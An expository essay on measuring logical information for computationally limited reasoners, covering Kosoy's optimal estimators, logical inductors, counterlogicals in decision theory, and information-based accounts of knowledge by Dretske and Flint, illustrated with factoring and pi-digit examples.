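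| Time-bounded complexity | Not if one-way functions exist | Not if one-way functions exist | For fast processing | Up to a small error |
| Usable information | No | No | For processing that V allows | Yes |
| HILL entropy | Not if one-way functions exist | Not in general, under the assumptions above | Not if one-way functions exist | Yes |
| Logical information | No | No guarantee | No | No guarantee |
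| One day's prices in a logical inductor | Yes | Only approached over time | Only approached over time | Only approached over time |

One response is that a quantity that doesn't obey these laws should not be called mutual information. Much of the practical value of Shannon's theory comes from the laws. Symmetry lets us speak of the information between two things without choosing a direction, and the chain rule lets engineers add up leaks from several sources. Anyone who applies this reasoning to a computational measure may be wrong by 99 bits, as in the envelope example. Whether a law fails also depends on the choice of computational entropy, so each result needs a separate proof for each measure.

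Finzi and colleagues instead attribute the conflict to an assumption in Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories that observers have unlimited computing power. Hirahara and colleagues strongly support this view. They prove that if no one-way function is secure against algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time, such algorithms can describe most strings from a samplable source almost as briefly as unlimited ones can. The laws of Kolmogorov complexity then hold on average for limited observers too. The assumption of unlimited computing power therefore explains the laws' failures better than treating each failure as a defect in a definition does, though the warning about borrowed proofs still applies.

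But limited computing power doesn't break the laws by itself. The reasoner who was unsure of conjectures A and B had limited computing power, yet its 0.28 bits obeyed all four laws because it had fixed joint probabilities and learned only by conditioning on them. The laws fail when learning one fact changes what the reasoner can compute next, as when the output of Y frees time to work on X. An unlimited observer has nothing left to compute, so it learns only by conditioning. A limited reasoner can keep every law by counting only what follows from its present probabilities, but it then leaves out everything it would discover by thinking further.

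## Whether there is a right predictor

Logical information is the change in a predictor's probabilities for one computation when it receives the result of another. One objection is that this change may measure only the predictor's ignorance, and nothing about the computations themselves, because what a reasoner discovers depends on how it thinks and for how long. TsviBT accepts that his definition uses ignorance to detect logical dependence. He doesn't think this is necessarily a fault, but says it seems to require "a canonical idea of prediction under logical uncertainty".

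Shannon's measure also describes somebody's ignorance. But an engineer can compare a receiver's uncertainty with how often each message arrives, and we can't do this for a predictor's uncertainty about a single number.

### A number with two prime factors

Let N be the product of two primes, X the smaller prime and Y one binary digit of the larger. A small example is N = 7,614,829, which Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines seeing on a licence plate. It equals 271 × 28,099. The larger prime is 110110111000011 in binary, and we can let Y be the eighth digit from the right, which is 1.

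Suppose a predictor knows that N has two prime factors and looks for the smaller one by dividing N by the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The smaller factor is 271, the 58th prime, so the predictor needs 58 divisions. If we give it X, it needs only one division to find the larger prime and read off Y.

| Time allowed | Probability of the true digit without X | Probability with X | Information from X (bits) |
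|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 division | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 to 57 divisions | About 0.5 | 1 | About 1 |
| 58 divisions or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The information rises and then falls as computing time grows. If both primes have 300 digits, the middle range of computing times is enormous. An ordinary computer can divide numbers of that size almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let it factor the primes' product within a human lifetime.

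The arithmetic is the same in every row, but there is no dependence relative to the most capable predictor. TsviBT points out that nothing is informative about Y for a predictor that can compute Y, because its answer is the same whatever other information it receives.

### Long lists and long pointers

A long knowledge base can make even a weak predictor too strong. If we allow it as much time to read each entry as one division takes, 58 entries give it enough time to factor N. We could have it look up only the entries relevant to Y, but we would need the measure itself to identify them.

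Another problem arises when X is part of a much larger computation. TsviBT hoped to use logical information to find familiar objects, such as chairs, inside large models of the world. To pick out part of a model, we need a pointer, a program that selects bits from the record of the model's computation. If the pointer is long, the predictor may take a long time to recognise that the bits describe a chair.

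For example, let Y be whether a certain chair falls over when someone tips it by 60 degrees. Suppose the predictor can compute Y directly in a million steps, but needs a billion steps to recognise the chair in the model. It can't use the model's chair in fewer than a million steps, and once it has a million it can compute Y without the model. The model's chair then carries no information about Y however many steps the predictor is allowed, even though both computations concern the same chair.

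TsviBT doesn't expect the same difficulty when the model itself contains a hard computation. If a program does a long calculation and then either stops or simulates a chair, a predictor can infer this from the code without doing the calculation. Once the predictor receives results that look like a chair, it can use the rest of the code.

### Information as a function of time

Since no single time allowance is right, we could report the information for all of them, as Kosoy does for probability. Someone who sees the licence plate can estimate the probability that N is prime as 1/ln N, or about 0.06. N is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the estimate rises by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4 to about 0.24. (Kosoy rounds earlier in the calculation and gets 22%.) If we continue with every prime up to 269, the estimate rises to just over 0.6, and then falls to 0 when we find that 271 divides N. Kosoy concludes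 that the probability should depend on how much time is available.

In the factoring example, the full curve is much more useful than a single figure. It distinguishes 271 from an irrelevant fact, such as a digit of pi, which would carry no information about Y at any allowance, and it shows that X saves 57 divisions.

However, the curve for the chair is also zero everywhere, so a flat curve doesn't prove that two computations are unrelated. The curve shows only whether having X makes Y easier to compute.

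The curve also depends on the predictor's method. If the predictor starts from 2,753, the largest prime below the square root of N, and works downwards, it needs 345 divisions to reach 271, so X remains informative up to a much larger allowance. A predictor that already stores the factors of N gains nothing from X at any allowance.

### Choosing the most accurate predictor

For a single question, the most accurate predictor is one that has the right answer built in, so choosing the most accurate predictor for each time limit isn't a useful way to remove this freedom. Usable information is zero for single facts for the same reason. To avoid this problem, Kosoy judges predictors by their average error over a family of questions.

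Let x be a random question of size k, and let f(x) be its correct answer, 0 or 1. A polynomial-time predictor P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an error that shrinks towards zero as k grows. Kosoy calls such predictors optimal polynomial-time estimators and considers several rules for how fast ε(k) must shrink.

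The resulting estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. If two answers exclude each other, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate for "one or the other". Under certain conditions the estimates are also well calibrated, so among large questions with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7, roughly 60% to 70% have the answer 1. For a hard-core bit, which no fast algorithm can guess better than a coin toss, always answering 1/2 is optimal.

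Factoring suits this approach because we can easily produce problems with known answers by multiplying two primes. Kosoy proves that when we can sample questions with their answers in this way, an optimal estimator exists under one of the looser rules for ε(k). The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on the sampled questions, picks the one with the smallest error and runs it on the new question.

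By definition, any two optimal predictors have the same average error apart from ε(k), so the average benefit of knowing X is also fixed. If fast algorithms can't predict the digit from N, knowing the smaller prime reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0, whichever optimal predictors we use. This benefit is essentially usable information, with squared error as the penalty and polynomial-time algorithms as the class of observers.

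### Single facts and families of instances

Kosoy also proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ by an amount that becomes small on average. They can still disagree completely about one number, because there are so many products of two 300-digit primes that changing the prediction for one barely affects the average error. Kosoy's criterion therefore determines how informative smaller primes are in general, but not how informative one particular prime is.

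We can't avoid this by using a family with only one question of each size. Suppose the kth question asks for binary digit number 2ᵏ of pi. An optimal predictor must do as well, to within ε(k), as a program that always answers 0 and a program that always answers 1. One of these programs is exactly right about each question, so the predictor must be almost certain of the right answer to every large question. If no fast algorithm computes these digits, no optimal predictor exists. Kosoy uses an argument of this kind to rule out optimal estimators for many problems, at least when the algorithm can't use stored hints for each size.

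An optimal estimator exists for every problem under the looser rule if the estimator is given hints, called advice strings. The hint for each size and time limit is the best program of a certain length. But finding the hints may take an enormous computation, and for some problems no algorithm can find them.

The result also depends on which family we choose. Suppose a predictor has time for 20 trial divisions. If the smaller prime always lies between 200 and 300, there are only 16 candidates, so the predictor can factor N every time and X carries 0 bits. If the smaller prime is equally likely to be any of the 143 three-digit primes, the predictor finds it only 14% of the time, and X carries about 0.86 bits on average. The number 7,614,829 belongs to both families, so we can't determine which average to use from the number alone.

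This matters little in cryptography, where the keys come from a known distribution. It matters more for Zhang's bound and the twin prime conjecture, which interest mathematicians because of what is special about them. Kosoy also doubts that every mathematical statement has a meaningful probability. A calculation of known length can settle a bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime, but a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers might never be settled.

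### Whether the choice washes out

TsviBT compares choosing a predictor to choosing a universal machine in Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so different machines give different predictions. TsviBT has some hope that differences between predictors will likewise "wash out" in cases large enough to be interesting.

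In Solomonoff's theory, the universal predictor provably does almost as well, on average over a long sequence, as any program Q that produces a probability distribution. An appendix to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains that the predictor gives Q's distribution a fixed share of its initial weight, equal to 2^(−|Q|)/C, where |Q| is the length of Q and C is a constant. Its total loss, measured in bits, can therefore exceed Q's by at most |Q| + log₂ C, however long the sequence is. If this bound is 1,000 bits, the average excess over a million predictions is at most 0.001 bits.

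*Predictability and Randomness* (2024) credits Levin with the theorem that one predictor in a broad class is optimal up to a constant. A result of this kind does not require a population of sequences. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a bound that holds for every individual sequence, although the size of the bound depends on how much information the rival predictor contains about that sequence.

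But for one pair of logical facts we need only one prediction. Learning X can supply at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no question on average, so an allowance of 1,000 bits is too loose to be useful. The universal predictor is also uncomputable, and it is optimal only within its class. It fails to predict the digits of Chaitin's Omega, while a predictor with access to the answers to the halting problem would predict them all correctly.

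Garrabrant and his co-authors developed logical induction at MIRI, a research institute that presented it as a counterpart for logical statements to Solomonoff's theory. They prove that a logical inductor's limiting prices do at least as well as the universal predictor, up to a constant factor, on sequences of facts that the axioms leave open. But in the limit every theorem has a price of 1, so no theorem carries information about another.

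The criterion does not constrain the prices on any single day. For two undecided sentences, we could therefore choose that day's prices for the four conjunctions to produce any amount of mutual information from 0 to 1 bit. Even the prices from Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm depend on arbitrary details. The algorithm numbers the traders and gives each one half the weight of the one before, so reordering them can change the prices.

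Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem either, because no algorithm can tell us in general how long to wait. Suppose one could calculate, for any theorem and any margin ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of the sentence and watch its price at the same time.
2. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof.
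3. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1. For some small margin, we eventually see a price that is too low for a theorem on that day.

The procedure would always end with the right answer, but no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that this limitation applies to every logical inductor.

### A theorem that would settle the matter

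To justify speaking of the logical information between two particular facts, we would need a theorem that good predictors agree about it. Let I(P, t) be the information that X carries about Y for predictor P when it has time t. The theorem would state that, for any two predictors P and Q that meet some criterion of good prediction,

|I(P, t) − I(Q, t′)| ≤ δ

where t′ is comparable to t and δ is well below 1 bit. It would have to hold for each pair X and Y above a certain size, and we would need to be able to calculate that size from P and Q. TsviBT's definition covers only computations with known running times, so the argument about deciding theorems does not rule this out.

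Kosoy's uniqueness theorem is similar but bounds only the average difference over a family. For logical inductors, even the analogue of Levin's theorem was apparently open in 2016. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, listed "Mutual dominance?" among the open questions in his seminar slides, presumably asking whether any two logical inductors perform equally well up to a constant.

Neither criterion can support the theorem as it stands, because each allows us to change a good predictor's answer for a single pair. A stricter criterion would have to exclude such changes by something other than long-run or average accuracy. For example, it could require the predictor's program to be much shorter than a description of X and Y, so that the program could not specify the pair and store an answer for it. The criterion would also have to exclude special rules for small groups of pairs that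 happen to include this one, since a short program could still contain such a rule. A length limit would not help with the twin prime conjecture, because even a very short program can contain the whole conjecture and an answer to it.

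## Supposing that a logical fact is false

Even if everyone agreed on a predictor, measuring the expected logical information between a computation X and another computation would require the predictor's estimates about impossible results. Expected information is an average over every output X might have, but logically X can have only one. A supposition that X has one of the other outputs is called a counterlogical, because it supposes that a logical fact is false.

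### The terms that need a counterlogical

If X has possible outputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the expected change in the predictor's view of Y is

Σ P(X = xᵢ|K) × D[P(Y|K), P(Y|K ∪ {X = xᵢ})]

Here D is any measure of how much the distribution for Y changes, such as the drop in entropy. Let X be a remote digit of pi that is in fact 7, and suppose the predictor gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1. If Dᵢ is the change when the predictor receives the digit i, the average has these parts:

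| Terms | Total weight | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × D₇ | 0.1 | The true result |
| 0.1 × (D₀ + … + D₆ + D₈ + D₉) | 0.9 | A counterlogical |

The average drop in entropy can depend heavily on how the predictor responds to counterlogicals. Suppose X outputs 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each, and receiving the true output moves the predictor's probability for Y from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers its entropy by 0.28 bits. If the false output would move the probability to 0.2, the average drop over the two outputs is also 0.28 bits. If the false output would leave it at 0.5, the average is only 0.14 bits.

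Shannon's formula contains the same terms, but they cause no problem for a reasoner with a fixed table of probabilities, like the one for conjectures A and B, because it can calculate them by division. A predictor instead has to form a belief about Y with the false result as one of its inputs.

### Explosion

Classical logic gives no useful answer to what would follow if the digit were 3. Since the digit is 7, we could conclude that 3 = 7. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 0 = 4, and dividing by 4 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal and Y has every possible output at once. This is an example of the principle of explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything.

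The LessWrong entry on logical uncertainty gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. A gambler gives each answer a probability of 0.5. But the wrong answer implies every statement, including that the gambler will win $1 billion, so the bet appears to be worth at least $500 million. The wrong answer also implies that the gambler will lose $1 billion, so the calculation is useless.

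The standard theories of "what if" statements, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, don't help either. In both theories, "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement is true whatever B is.

### After a proof

Until a sentence is proved or disproved, a logical inductor can use its conditional prices, each a ratio of two prices, to estimate what would be true if the sentence were false. Garrabrant and colleagues would like a reasoner to keep giving sensible answers after the sentence is proved. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Before the proof, a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, some elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) would lack a property called modularity.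 This still seems a better answer than "1 would equal 2", although both now follow from the theorem's being false.

They can't guarantee that a logical inductor will give the better answer. Its price for "Fermat's last theorem is false" must approach zero, and we can't divide by zero. Even while the price of a sentence ψ is positive, the ratio of the price of "φ and ψ" to the price of ψ may be meaningless. Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, shares in both sentences are worthless, so no trader can profit by keeping the ratio sensible. We could set the ratio to 1 by convention whenever the price of ψ reaches zero, but then every φ would have probability 1 given ψ, just as the principle of explosion implies.

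### A true result and a result someone shows us

TsviBT would instead add the false result to the knowledge base, but sees no reason to expect the predictor to respond sensibly, because it might stop believing that X is related to Y.

For example, suppose X adds two even numbers and Y adds 1 to their sum. If the predictor reads that X outputs 4,001, it could infer that Y outputs 4,002. But two even numbers can't have an odd sum, so the predictor could instead infer that X is not doing addition and ignore X's output when predicting Y. The terms for odd outputs would then be zero, even though X determines Y.

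What a predictor should infer also depends on how it came to receive the result. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 and knows of several numerical tests. Each test is certain to pass if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, she gives each test an independent probability of 0.5 of passing. A colleague now shows her that test A passed:

| How the colleague chose the test | Her probability for the conjecture |
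|---|---|
| Chose test A before running it | 0.67 |
| Ran two tests and picked one that passed | 0.57 |
| Ran ten tests and picked one that passed | 0.50 |

The logical fact about test A is the same in every row, but only the first figure measures what that fact contributes.

The problem is worse for false results, because a colleague who reports only true results would never report one. A predictor who suspects that the digit is not 3 and then reads that it is 3 would naturally conclude that the list contains errors. The predictor would learn nothing about what Y would be if the digit were 3.

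### Avoiding false suppositions

We can avoid counterlogicals by keeping only the term for X's true output. But then we have to run X to find out how informative it is, so the measure can't help us decide whether running X is worthwhile.

Some measures of dependence don't involve suppositions. Algorithmic mutual information compares the actual results, but it is negligible when short programs produce them. Usable information averages over a family of questions in which X's other outputs really occur, but its value depends on the family we choose.

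Another option is to use the beliefs an agent had before it settled the question. *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, a forum post, starts from a graph of what an agent explicitly knows. An agent that hasn't factored 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 3 × 3,871 = 11,613 is not prime and has exactly four divisors. In fact 3,871 = 7 × 7 × 79, so 11,613 has twelve. The post proposes that an agent that discovers this factorization can still reason from the supposition if it cuts the link between "3,871 is prime" and the knowledge that refutes it.

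It is hard to know how much else the agent should give up. It can't give up only "7 × 553 = 3,871", because 7 × 500 = 3,500 and 7 × 53 = 371, which add up to 3,871. It would also have to give up one of these calculations or a general rule of arithmetic, and its choice would affect its answers to other questions. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) raise the same difficulty for algorithms in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by producing a different output, and how this would affect other algorithms. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful.

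A complete table of earlier probabilities doesn't determine what would be true if a logical fact were false, either. Suppose A and Y are bits, and a reasoner gives each of their four combinations a probability of 0.25. The table fits both a rule that Y would have been the same if A had been different and a rule that Y would have flipped. *Counterfactuals Thick and Thin*, another forum post, calls any rule that fits the probabilities a thin counterfactual. A thick concept of counterfactuals, such as Pearl's causal one, also determines which rule is right. According to the post, nobody had yet formalised a thick concept for logical uncertainty.

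### When optimal predictors agree

Kosoy proves that good predictors do agree about counterfactual cases if the questions where the supposition is true are not too rare. Kosoy's optimal estimators answer random questions from a family, so a supposition can be true for some questions and false for others. We can estimate an answer given the supposition by finding the best estimator on only the questions where the supposition is true. Under Kosoy's condition, dividing two ordinary estimates, as we do to get a conditional probability, works equally well.

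Such an estimator also gives a number when the supposition is false. In general that number could be anything, because errors on those questions don't count against the estimator. But if no fast algorithm can tell, for any question, that the supposition is likely to be false, then any two optimal estimators give nearly the same numbers on average, even for questions where it is false.

More formally, let x be a random question of size k, and let f(x) be its answer. Let L be the set of questions for which the supposition is true, and let R be an optimal estimator of whether x is in L. Let P and Q be optimal estimators of f on the questions in L. If R(x) ≥ ε(k) × Pr[L] for every x, where ε(k) is positive, then

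E[(P(x) − Q(x))²] ≤ δ(k) / (ε(k) × Pr[L])

The average on the left covers all questions, in L or not. The δ(k) on the right is an error of the size that the definition of optimality allows, so the result is useful only if ε(k) × Pr[L] is not too small. The theorem also limits the length of the questions and uses a version of optimality in which no fast algorithm can find a pattern in an estimator's errors.

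The proof relies on Kosoy's uniqueness theorem, by which P and Q nearly agree on the questions in L. If they disagreed substantially on questions outside L, comparing them would be a fast way to detect that the supposition is false. An optimal R would then have to assign those questions a probability near zero, which the condition rules out.

For example, let each question consist of a one-way function's output and a visible bit c. Let B be the function's hard-core bit, and let f be the exclusive or of B and c. Since no fast algorithm can predict B, an optimal R can always answer 1/2. If we suppose B is 1, f is 1 − c, which is easy to compute. By Kosoy's theorem, any optimal estimator for this supposition must give an answer close to 1 − c on nearly all questions, including those where B is 0 and the true answer is c. Surely 1 − c is the right answer to what f would be if B were 1.

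The theorem applies only to counterlogicals whose supposition is true for some questions in the family and stays hard to refute. It doesn't cover "Fermat's last theorem is false", which is never true. If the estimators had enough time to compute B, R would be near zero whenever B is 0, and their answers to those questions could be anything.

### Impossible worlds

Daniel Nolan took a more direct approach in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997) by allowing worlds in which logical facts are false. He supposes that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. An impossible world need not contain everything that follows from its facts, so the digit can be 3 in a world where 0 and 1 are still different. Philosophers are still developing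 logics for statements about what would be true if something impossible had happened, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

To measure information, we would also need a probability for each impossible world. Hintikka's surface information and Garber's treatment of old evidence both left a similar choice open.

*Counterfactual Induction*, a forum proposal, uses the lengths of proofs to assign values to sentences when a false sentence A is supposed true. If the shortest derivation of a contradiction from A takes 1,000 symbols and adding φ shortens it to 100, φ fits badly with A and gets a value of 0.1, the ratio of the two lengths. But if φ has nothing to do with A, neither φ nor its negation shortens the derivation, so both get a value of 1, although the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. With both values that high, traders can't profit from fluctuations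 in the prices, so the prices may never settle.

Garrabrant had also conjectured, informally, that proof length could identify the real consequences of a false supposition. Roughly, if B has a short proof from A but "not B" does not, then B would be true if A were. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two options. Option 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while option 2 yields 5. The agent chooses option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

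1. Suppose the agent chooses option 1. Peano arithmetic then proves that choosing it pays 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can check this proof, so it also proves that the agent chooses option 1.
3. It therefore proves that the payment is 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Option 1 therefore pays 0.

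This is a short proof that choosing option 1 would pay 0. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent chooses option 2, and it seems clear that option 1 would have paid 10.

### Who needs counterlogicals

Functional decision theory needs counterlogicals because its agents compare what would follow from different outputs of their own algorithm, though only one output is logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory, and that the theory's agents need to answer only narrower questions, such as how a prediction would change if the algorithm's output were different. They acknowledge that nobody has a satisfying account of this reasoning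 yet, but they think people's ability to do it fairly well shows that reasonable methods exist.

However, the twin prime conjecture is still open, so this example only supports reasoning about facts that nobody has settled. That may be enough for an agent that can't predict its own choice, but an agent that can prove things about itself risks a "spurious counterfactual". If it is offered $5 or $10, it might prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and therefore take the $5. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false supposition implies anything. Benson-Tilsen describes a way to train a logical inductor on an agent's actual choices but thinks the method probably has this problem.

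Causal decision theorists don't need counterlogicals. They suppose only that the agent's physical act is different, and a cosmic ray striking the agent's computer could cause that without changing any logical fact. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, defend Lewis's view that every statement with an impossible supposition is trivially true.

An agent could also consider a simplified model of the world that leaves out its own source code, so that either choice is possible in the model. But if the model also leaves out how a predictor arrived at its forecast and treats the forecast as a fixed fact, changing the agent's choice no longer changes the forecast, and the model loses the dependence that functional decision theory relies on.

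## Whether information between beliefs and facts amounts to knowledge

An agent's beliefs can carry information about a fact the agent doesn't know. To ask what else knowledge requires, we first have to decide whose probabilities to use to measure the information. They could belong to an outside modeller, the agent itself or a predictor with limited computing time.

### Whose probabilities we use

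An outside modeller is unsure what state the agent is in, perhaps because the modeller hasn't seen what the agent has seen. The modeller assigns a probability to each combination of the agent's state and the fact, then calculates the mutual information between the two. We could test a thermometer this way. But if the modeller is logically omniscient, an agent's belief about a theorem carries 0 bits of information about the theorem, however carefully the agent has checked the proof.

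Information calculated from the agent's own probabilities, such as the 0.28 bits between conjectures A and B, measures how much the agent expects to learn about one fact from another. It doesn't measure how well the agent's beliefs match the facts.

A limited predictor can be unsure both of a logical fact and of what an agent will conclude about it. Suppose a program reports whether a remote digit of pi is even. The predictor has no time to run the program or compute the digit, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It trusts the report to be right with probability 0.99, whichever answer the program gives. Its joint probabilities are then:

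| | Program reports "even" | Program reports "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Digit is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Digit is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Before the report, the predictor has 1 bit of uncertainty about the digit. Afterwards it has 0.99 log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.08 bits, so it gains about 0.92 bits. Other predictors gain different amounts from the same report:

| Predictor | Information from the report (bits) |
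|---|---|
| Trusts the report to 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Trusts the report to 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Trusts the report to 0.5 | 0 |
| Trusts the report to 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Already knows the digit | 0 |

A predictor that gives the report a 0.01 probability of being correct gains as much information from it as one that gives it 0.99, because the first predictor believes the opposite of whatever the program reports. A predictor that already knows the digit gains no information, even if the program is perfectly reliable, so a gain of zero doesn't show that the program lacks knowledge of the digit.

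A high figure also doesn't show that the program is right. Its report on this one question is either correct or not, and the 0.99 is how much the predictor trusts it. If the report is correct, the predictor's probability for the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of 0.99 bits. If it is wrong, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a loss of 5.64 bits. A predictor could place the same trust in a program that prints "even" or "odd" at random. A record of the program's answers to similar questions would expose this mistake, but we would then have to choose which questions count as similar.

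The same method measures dependence between two agents' beliefs. Suppose two programs report on the digit, and the predictor gives each a 0.95 probability of being right and expects their errors to be independent. Then it expects the reports to agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and they share about 0.55 bits. If both programs run the same code on the same input, their reports share 1 bit, but each report carries only 0.71 bits about the digit, because a bug in the shared code would make both reports wrong. The choices of the twins in the prisoner's dilemma would also share 1 bit for a predictor that couldn't tell what they would choose.

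### Belief caused by information

Philosophers have tried to define knowledge in terms of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske analyses knowledge as belief that information causes. His definition of information, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats, uses two conditions. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

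P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

The information must also cause the belief in the right way. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause and knock three times again. If you recognise the pattern and therefore believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. You don't know it if any knock would have convinced you and someone else could have been at the door, even though the pattern carried the information.

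Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information with probability 0.91 each but not their conjunction, whose probability would be about 0.83 if they were independent. Information could also disappear along a chain of copies, even if every copy met the standard. And if we draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls, we don't know that it is red before we look, although the probability is 0.94.

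The requirement lets us ignore some possible errors. A voltmeter's spring could in principle behave like putty, but Dretske sets the probability of such events to 0 when he considers what we can learn from the voltmeter's reading. He argues that no signal would carry any information without some fixed background. By this standard, the report about the digit of pi gives the predictor knowledge only if the predictor can treat a wrong report as irrelevant in the same way.

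Mathematics poses a more basic problem. A necessary truth has probability 1 whatever the signal is, so every signal meets the first condition. Under that condition alone, a ringing telephone would carry the information that there are infinitely many primes. No signal meets the second condition, because the probability was already 1, so even a proof carries no information about its theorem. Dretske avoids the problem by restricting his analysis to perceptual knowledge of facts that could have been otherwise.

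Dretske's account still covers some beliefs that take calculation. He holds that if nothing can be F without being G, a signal that carries the information that s is F also carries the information that s is G. A licence plate that shows 7,614,829 therefore carries the information that its number is divisible by 271. This is a fact about the plate, which could have shown another number. A driver who guesses that the number is divisible by 271 doesn't know it, because the guess doesn't depend on the relevant property of the digits. But someone who sees that another plate's number ends in 5 and concludes that it is divisible by 5 knows that it is.

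Dretske makes a similar point about a child who learns to recognise water. Every sample contains oxygen atoms, but the child hasn't learned to recognise oxygen, which we can check by showing the child rust or air. We could likewise test the driver with other plates. But we can't run such a test for the twin prime conjecture, which has no changing input.

One repair would be to use a limited predictor's probabilities in Dretske's definition, with the predictor's knowledge base in place of k. A proof could then carry the information that a theorem is true, because the predictor's probability can start below 1. But the definition would lose some of the properties that Dretske wanted. A predictor can be certain of something false, whereas his theory allows no false information. Information might also fail to pass along a chain of copies. A predictor might infer B from C and A from B, but run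 out of time before inferring A from C alone.

### The computer and its case

In a series of forum posts, *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) tries to define knowledge without starting from beliefs or agents. He calls the ideas in-progress thinking. In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, to claim that knowledge is accumulating in one part of it. Flint hopes that an answer would help us recognise machines that know more than we expected.

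Flint considers mutual information between a region and the rest of the system because physical resemblance is not an adequate test for knowledge. A paper map may look like the coastline it represents, but a map in a computer's memory does not.

Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find an object and records where it is. We can't calculate mutual information from one arrangement, so we run the experiment many times with the object in different places. If there are eight equally likely places and the computer always finds the object, its memory then shares 3 bits of information with the object's location. We don't need to know how the computer encodes the location, or even that it is a computer.

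But light from the object also strikes the computer's case. Each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond, so over time the exact arrangement of the case's atoms can come to share a lot of information with the object's location. By this measure, the case may contain as much knowledge as the computer. Flint makes the same point about a rock that orbits the Earth and absorbs light from human activity.

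A machine that maps itself presents a different difficulty. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor seems to be gaining knowledge, but its mutual information with itself always equals its full entropy. The same is true of a rock, whether or not the rock does anything.

This example is less troubling because we can compare the part of memory that holds the diagram with the processor. Over many trials with different processors, the mutual information between the two would rise as the computer drew its diagram. But a complete map of oneself is not enough for knowing logical facts. A program may have a perfect copy of its own code and still not know what it will output, because it hasn't done the calculation.

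Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it also has to be useful and accessible. The case clearly supports the claim that information is not sufficient. But under Shannon's measure, information is not necessary for mathematical knowledge, since mathematicians know many theorems and all of them have zero entropy. Measuring information relative to a limited predictor helps only if the predictor can't already predict the theorem. For example, a child who has learned that 7 × 8 = 56 knows it, even though the child's answer adds no information for a predictor that can multiply.

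### Abstraction layers and action

Flint next tries to exclude the case by looking only at digital abstraction layers. A layer groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer, many arrangements of electrons count as a 1 and many others as a 0, and we can predict what the computer will do next from these 1s and 0s alone. Similarly, we can describe each position in a strand of DNA by one of four bases, which takes 2 bits, and ignore exactly where the atoms are.

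Under this definition, knowledge is mutual information between the groups in a region and the detailed state of the whole system. This includes the computer's record of the object's location, but not the scattered marks on the computer's case. It also includes the machine that maps itself, because its digital memory gains mutual information with its physical structure.

The counterexample to defining knowledge as mutual information is a computer that only records everything its camera sees. Another computer might use the same images to build a model of its surroundings and then delete them. The recorder has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings, because processing data can't add any. Under this definition, as Flint notes, the recorder has more knowledge than a person who can't recall past observations but can build models from them and act on those models. The scandal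 of deduction raises the same problem, since deduction seems to produce knowledge without adding information.

His last candidate, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, concerns what a system does. A computer must send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. At first it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it tracks the satellite, its chance of success rises for the satellite's true position and falls for the others. Knowledge therefore makes its performance depend more on how the world is.

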